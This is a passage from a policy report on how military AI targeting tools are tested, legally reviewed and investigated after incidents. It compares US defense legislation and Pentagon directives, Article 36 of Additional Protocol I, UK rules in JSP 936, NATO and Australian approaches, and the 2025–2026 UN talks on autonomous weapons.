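Much would depend on what "materially influence" means. A unit could argue that the screen only sorts information and that officers would have chosen the same targets without it. Testers could settle this by giving two groups of officers the same intelligence, only one of them with the tool, and comparing the targets they choose.

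Section 1512 would require the chief AI office to create a framework for bringing new models quickly onto the Pentagon's shared AI platforms, including rules for security, authorization and governance. A single process could spare each military service from repeating the same security checks. But the framework would work much better alongside the revalidation rules in section 1513, because without them the Pentagon would have a new duty to deploy models quickly and no matching duty to retest them.

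The version that the Senate Armed Services Committee reported on June 16 went further on weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, it would have written the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary could no longer abolish it alone. It would have required that operators be able to supervise and stop covered systems, and that the systems record the data and logic behind target selection. It also called for a repository of failures and near misses, and would have banned the use of AI in the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI.

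Republicans on the committee accepted this language, most of which came from a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. DOT&E would have had to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. But DOT&E's staff already have more programs than they can handle, and they couldn't do that job properly if the office lost two-thirds of its funding, as the Pentagon's budget request proposed. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong protections in the final bill.

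The compromise text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on December 8 keeps several provisions on testing. In the House of Representatives' copy, section 212 deals with DOT&E's deputy directors and access to its annual reports, which suggests that lawmakers took up GAO's question about rank. Section 218 would revise an alternative test pathway for certain programs. Section 217 covers a repository and regional test hubs. In the House subcommittee's version, that repository was a directory of places to test weapons, with their equipment and booking contacts. It would help a small company find a range, but it isn't the store of test data that GAO asked about.

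Neither section 1512 nor section 1513 appears in the part of the compromise that covers research and testing. Like the incident program, both came from Title XV of the House subcommittee's text, so any version that survived is most likely in Title XV of the compromise. If section 1513 doesn't become law, the Pentagon still has to revise Directive 3000.09 under the White House order of June 5, but it could leave targeting tools out of the directive and shorten the testing that Senator Gallego was worried about.

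## What do other countries and international law require?

Directive 3000.09 is only Pentagon policy, so Washington can decide whether it covers targeting tools. Many other countries start from a treaty, Additional Protocol I, which was added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Australia, Russia and China. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not, although the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own rules.

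Article 36 doesn't specify how to carry out the review or who should do it, and states don't have to publish the result.

### What lawyers need from testers

Lawyers reviewing a weapon check whether a treaty bans it outright, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon would inevitably cause unnecessary suffering or hit civilians and soldiers alike. They can mostly answer this from a rifle's design, but for a drone that picks its own targets, the answer depends on how often it attacks the wrong thing, which they need test results to know.

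Suppose a lawyer reviews a drone that attacks whatever the launcher recognizer flags. The recognizer's precision was 75 percent in the test footage but would be 11 percent on a road with few launchers, where about eight attacks in nine would hit something else. The lawyer might approve the drone for general use after seeing only the first figure, but after seeing both should at least forbid its use on ordinary roads. The lawyer might still approve it for a stretch of desert that civilians have left. The law sets no minimum precision, so the lawyer should state which test results and conditions the approval relies on.

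Soldiers can still use an approved weapon illegally. Article 57 of the same protocol requires the people planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They have this duty whatever software they use, and they can't learn from a legal review of the software whether a particular target record is ten years out of date.

### Updates and targeting tools

Article 36 covers "new" weapons but gives no test for when a software update makes a weapon new. In the UK, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) describes legal review as iterative and accepts that another review "would be appropriate" if an update materially changed a weapon. The Lords committee had asked for thresholds that would trigger a new review, but the government didn't give any. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*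 (2025) finds that Directive 3000.09 similarly doesn't define the "substantial" model updates that require revalidation.

Lawyers could largely solve this by listing the facts their approval depends on. Suppose they approve the drone on the understanding that it attacks only launchers, operates only over empty desert, and wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless vehicles. If an update only saves battery power, the approval stands once regression tests confirm that nothing else has changed. Adding fuel trucks to the target list reopens the review, and so does moving the drone to a city, even with no change to the software. If the developers retrain the model, the testers have to show again that its error rate is below the limit.

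It is less clear whether Article 36 covers decision-support tools. A state could argue that a missile is a weapon but the software used to target it is an office tool. Another could reply that software which largely determines what the missile hits is part of the "means or method of warfare". The protocol doesn't settle the question, so a state that takes the narrower view may never review its targeting tools. The broader view seems better for any tool that changes which targets officers choose.

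### The duty to investigate war crimes

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 bind almost every state, including the United States. They require states to search for people suspected of "grave breaches", such as the wilful killing of prisoners, and to try them or hand them over for trial. Additional Protocol I adds deliberate attacks on civilians to the list and requires commanders to report breaches. In a 2005 study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross concluded that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces.

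These duties apply only when a crime is suspected, and war crimes generally require intent or, on some views, recklessness. An operator who honestly mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher has probably not committed one. Investigators may have to look into the strike to establish that the mistake was honest, but they can then close the case even if the model will keep flagging rigs as launchers. The duties don't cover near misses or most friendly-fire accidents. The Minab strike is different because the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. If so, the United States has to investigate it, whether or not AI played a part.

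The European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the United Kingdom but not the United States, can also require an inquiry into deaths abroad. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an airstrike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, mistakenly believing that only insurgents were around them, and many civilians died. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Germany had a duty to investigate and that its criminal investigation had been adequate. Such an investigation establishes how people died and whether anyone is to blame. If AI had been involved, investigators might have needed to rerun the model, but the convention contains no general duty to repair or retest a system.

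### Joint Service Publication 936

The main British rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. Its compulsory part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers target recognition, autonomous systems, language models and decision-support tools, so it would apply to the headquarters screen that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. It exempts search engines, predictive text on phones and low-risk office software.

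Each use of AI gets one of five risk ratings. An individual command can approve uses rated minor or moderate. Uses rated major go to a department-wide committee, and the most serious cases go to the ministry's second permanent secretary (a senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention.

The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended, but they often don't. For example, hurried operators let through four times as many of the recognizer's wrong flags as unhurried ones. A rating based on the unhurried group could be too low, and the decision could then go to too junior an official. Assessors should therefore use results from operators working at a wartime pace.

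The publication separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. Even the compulsory duties leave a good deal to judgment:

| Subject | What teams must do | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification | Whether they can collect the verification data separately |
| Tests before use | Cover the operating envelope, its edges and inputs beyond it | How much evidence the risk justifies |
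| Updates | Test both old and new behavior | How much loss of old performance to accept |
| Monitoring | Watch the system's performance and its surroundings | How often to check |
| Unacceptable behavior | Take the system out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it | Where the limits of acceptable behavior lie |

The cover note describes the publication as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The rules bind ministry staff but aren't a statute, and they apply to suppliers mainly through contracts. The publication sets no deadline for reporting an AI incident and no procedure for investigating one, so the ministry has to rely on its general safety and discipline rules.

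### Officers who don't test

The UK Ministry of Defence requires each of its main parts to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organizations with one, from the Army to the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads. These officers make sure someone is managing AI risks, and they submit yearly assurance statements backed by evidence that auditors can check. They don't develop, test or certify systems, so a satisfactory statement is evidence about how an organization manages AI but doesn't show whether its recognizer can tell a launcher from a crane.

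The ministry based its report on these statements. The report describes the arrangements as "at a formative stage" and found that the biggest challenge in all the statements was a shortage of qualified staff. It concludes that oversight matches the amount of AI each organization uses, but this is the ministry's assessment of itself. It recommends having more junior AI officers in military units, whose duties would include reporting AI incidents, much as safety officers report mishaps. The report doesn't give the number of incidents so far or list the "recommendations" it urges the ministry to act on.

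### British testing in 2026

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, covers military equipment in general. It calls for testing throughout a system's life, using simulation, test ranges and data from exercises and operations. The ministry's reason is that it can no longer afford realistic live tests of its most complex systems in Britain. British ranges can't easily reproduce the jamming of a real war, and foreign satellites observe tests there. Some software may also need updates within minutes or hours.

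The ministry describes this as moving from "testing performance to coaching it". Early feedback helps developers, but testers who have spent months helping to improve a system may find it harder to fail it. People who weren't involved therefore still need to make the final judgment. The guidance sets out plans and principles but no specific test procedures for AI.

The ministry has also built the AI Model Arena, which compares companies' models. The UK Government announced that the Arena would assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security, before the fuller tests that precede deployment. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that it went live in March 2026. The Arena could save testers from spending weeks on a poor model, but a good result there does not show that a model will work on a drone with tired operators.

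For later stages, the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook with templates for model cards, which record a model's purpose, performance and limits. According to *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary by Whittaker, the handbook also recommends system cards, because a model card can't show the risks of the whole system. The handbook's section on law and ethics was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote the summary.

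CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have sped up purchasing without necessarily dealing with what makes AI different, and recommends, among other things, redesigning contracts to suit AI. JSP 936 advises teams to consider access to a supplier's data and algorithms when writing contracts, but doesn't require them to obtain it. A team that doesn't secure this access may be unable to investigate a failure properly.

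### Caution from the Lords, speed from the Commons

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapons. The committee warned that testing an autonomous weapon against every possible situation might be impossible, and asked the government to develop test standards. The government agreed that rigorous testing was necessary and promised to review its standards, but set no deadline. JSP 936, published in November 2024, provided some of what the committee wanted.

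The government refused to define autonomous weapons because it worried that campaigners for a ban would use an official definition as their starting point while Russia was at war in Ukraine. After the committee recommended regular independent audits, the government promised only to "examine options" for outside expertise in overseeing AI, possibly including an independent body.

In January 2025, by contrast, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) urged the ministry to become more comfortable with taking risks and developing systems quickly. The committee left the safety of lethal weapons to the Lords because a Lords committee had already studied it. This avoided duplication, but it means that the committee that regularly examines the ministry's work chose not to look at how to make faster adoption safe.

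### NATO and Australia

NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in February 2023 and planned to finish it that year. In November 2024, JSP 936 still described the standard as under development. NATO's 2024 AI strategy also called for alliance-wide arrangements for testing and evaluation. The need for them became more urgent in 2025, when NATO bought its own version of Maven.

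A common certificate could save allies from repeating one another's tests, but only if they use the system in similar conditions. National rules also differ. Under JSP 936, British officials must satisfy themselves that AI from abroad meets UK policy. The requirement is weaker when Britain shares its own AI, as officials "should" satisfy themselves, as far as possible, that allies will use it in line with that policy. If an allied strike goes wrong, each country is still responsible for investigating its own forces.

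Australia described how it controls weapons in "System of Control", a 2019 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva. The controls begin with law and design, continue through testing, training and the limits that commanders set for an operation, and end with an evaluation after the weapon has been used. Somebody can restrict the weapon at each stage, so human control doesn't depend entirely on the person who launches it. Australia has also published an account of its Article 36 reviews.

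Frontline units need more detailed instructions than that paper contains. An article in The Cove offers five draft procedures for units because official doctrine does not yet provide them. The article covers commanders' responsibility for targets that algorithms recommend.

### Agreements without inspectors

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom and Australia. They agree that militaries should test AI rigorously throughout its life, within clearly defined uses. Militaries should also keep documentation that auditors can check, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a system keeps learning in service, militaries should make sure its critical safety features haven't deteriorated. The declaration sets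 no procedure for investigating incidents or reporting them to other states.

A group of unofficial experts went further. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) explains that American, Chinese, Indian and European participants spent almost two years agreeing on 22 practices. China hasn't endorsed the Political Declaration, but the Chinese experts, who didn't speak for their government, accepted this detailed advice.

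*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) calls for new tests before each deployment to a different environment. The experts also propose standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". States would decide in advance which events require an investigation, whether it should stay within one country, and how much investigators may see and publish. Until states have more experience with military AI, the experts advise them to follow the precautionary principle, which means pausing and reviewing when the effects of a new system are unknown or disputed. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy takes almost the opposite approach.

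The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, has an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's 2019 guiding principles call for legal reviews and for risk assessment during design and testing. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group added in its 2023 report that states should train operators and limit a weapon's targets and the duration and scope of its operations, and that they must not deploy a weapon that can't comply with the law.

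| Text | Testing and monitoring | After an incident | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Legal review, which needs test evidence | Nothing specific | Yes, for parties | Each state |
| Political Declaration | Testing and monitoring throughout a system's life | Ability to switch the system off | No | Each state |
| CNAS model practices | Continual testing, including after updates and moves | Proposed standards for investigations | No | Nobody |
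| Weapons-convention texts of 2019 and 2023 | Risk assessment, operator training and limits on use | Accountability under existing law | No, except where they restate existing law | Each state |

Article 36 is the only clearly binding text in the table, and it has the least detail about testing. The protocol also provides for an international fact-finding commission, but the commission can investigate only with the consent of the states concerned, and it was meant for serious violations of the laws of war rather than software faults.

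### The weapons talks of 2025 and 2026

The expert group then tried to settle the elements of a possible new agreement. Its draft of December 18, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The headquarters screen would again fall outside the rules under that description, because it does not engage targets. The group had agreed on the wording only provisionally, and no part would be final until it had agreed on everything.

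The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, and its chair presented it to the committee preparing the convention's next Review Conference, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains a set of elements and deliberately leaves open whether they will become a treaty. In a statement recorded by the United Nations, Turkey insisted that references to human control and judgment created no legal standards beyond existing law. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding agreement. The United States and Russia oppose a new binding agreement.

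Support for negotiations has grown quickly. WILPF, a women's peace organization, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March 2026. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among the states ready to negotiate. But the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block a treaty that most members want.

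States scheduled the Review Conference, which had the power to open treaty talks, for November 16–20, 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will. In March the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters that without agreement some countries might pursue a separate treaty elsewhere. Either route would probably take years. A separate treaty could have stricter rules on testing and incidents because countries that objected couldn't veto them, but it wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, which might include those with the most advanced weapons.

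### Sharing findings despite secrecy

States have good reasons to keep some test results secret. If an army publishes that its recognizer found only three of ten launchers under nets, its enemies will hide their launchers under nets. If an incident report shows that the model mistakes drilling rigs for launchers, an enemy could park old rigs in the desert so that the army wastes shells on them. But secrecy can also hide negligence, and the Lords committee warned that it "must not be used to sidestep accountability". The UK government promised to share suitable information about classified programs with Parliament through appropriate channels, and it had given the committee private briefings.

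The international experts suggest that states could publish their methods even when they can't publish results. These methods include standards for test records, criteria for how strict tests must be, how officials rate the severity of accidents, and procedures for legal reviews. Outsiders could then see, for example, whether a country requires an independent test set, but not whether a particular weapon had passed.

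After an incident, a state could write three versions of its report. The public version would give the harm, the general type of system, the main cause and whether the repair had passed a retest. The version for allies with the same system would add the conditions in which it failed, so that they could restrict their own systems. The full version, with the video and the model's outputs, would go to testers and cleared legislators. If the reports about Minab are right, the public version could include the main finding, because an enemy would gain little from learning that an analyst's note never reached the target database.
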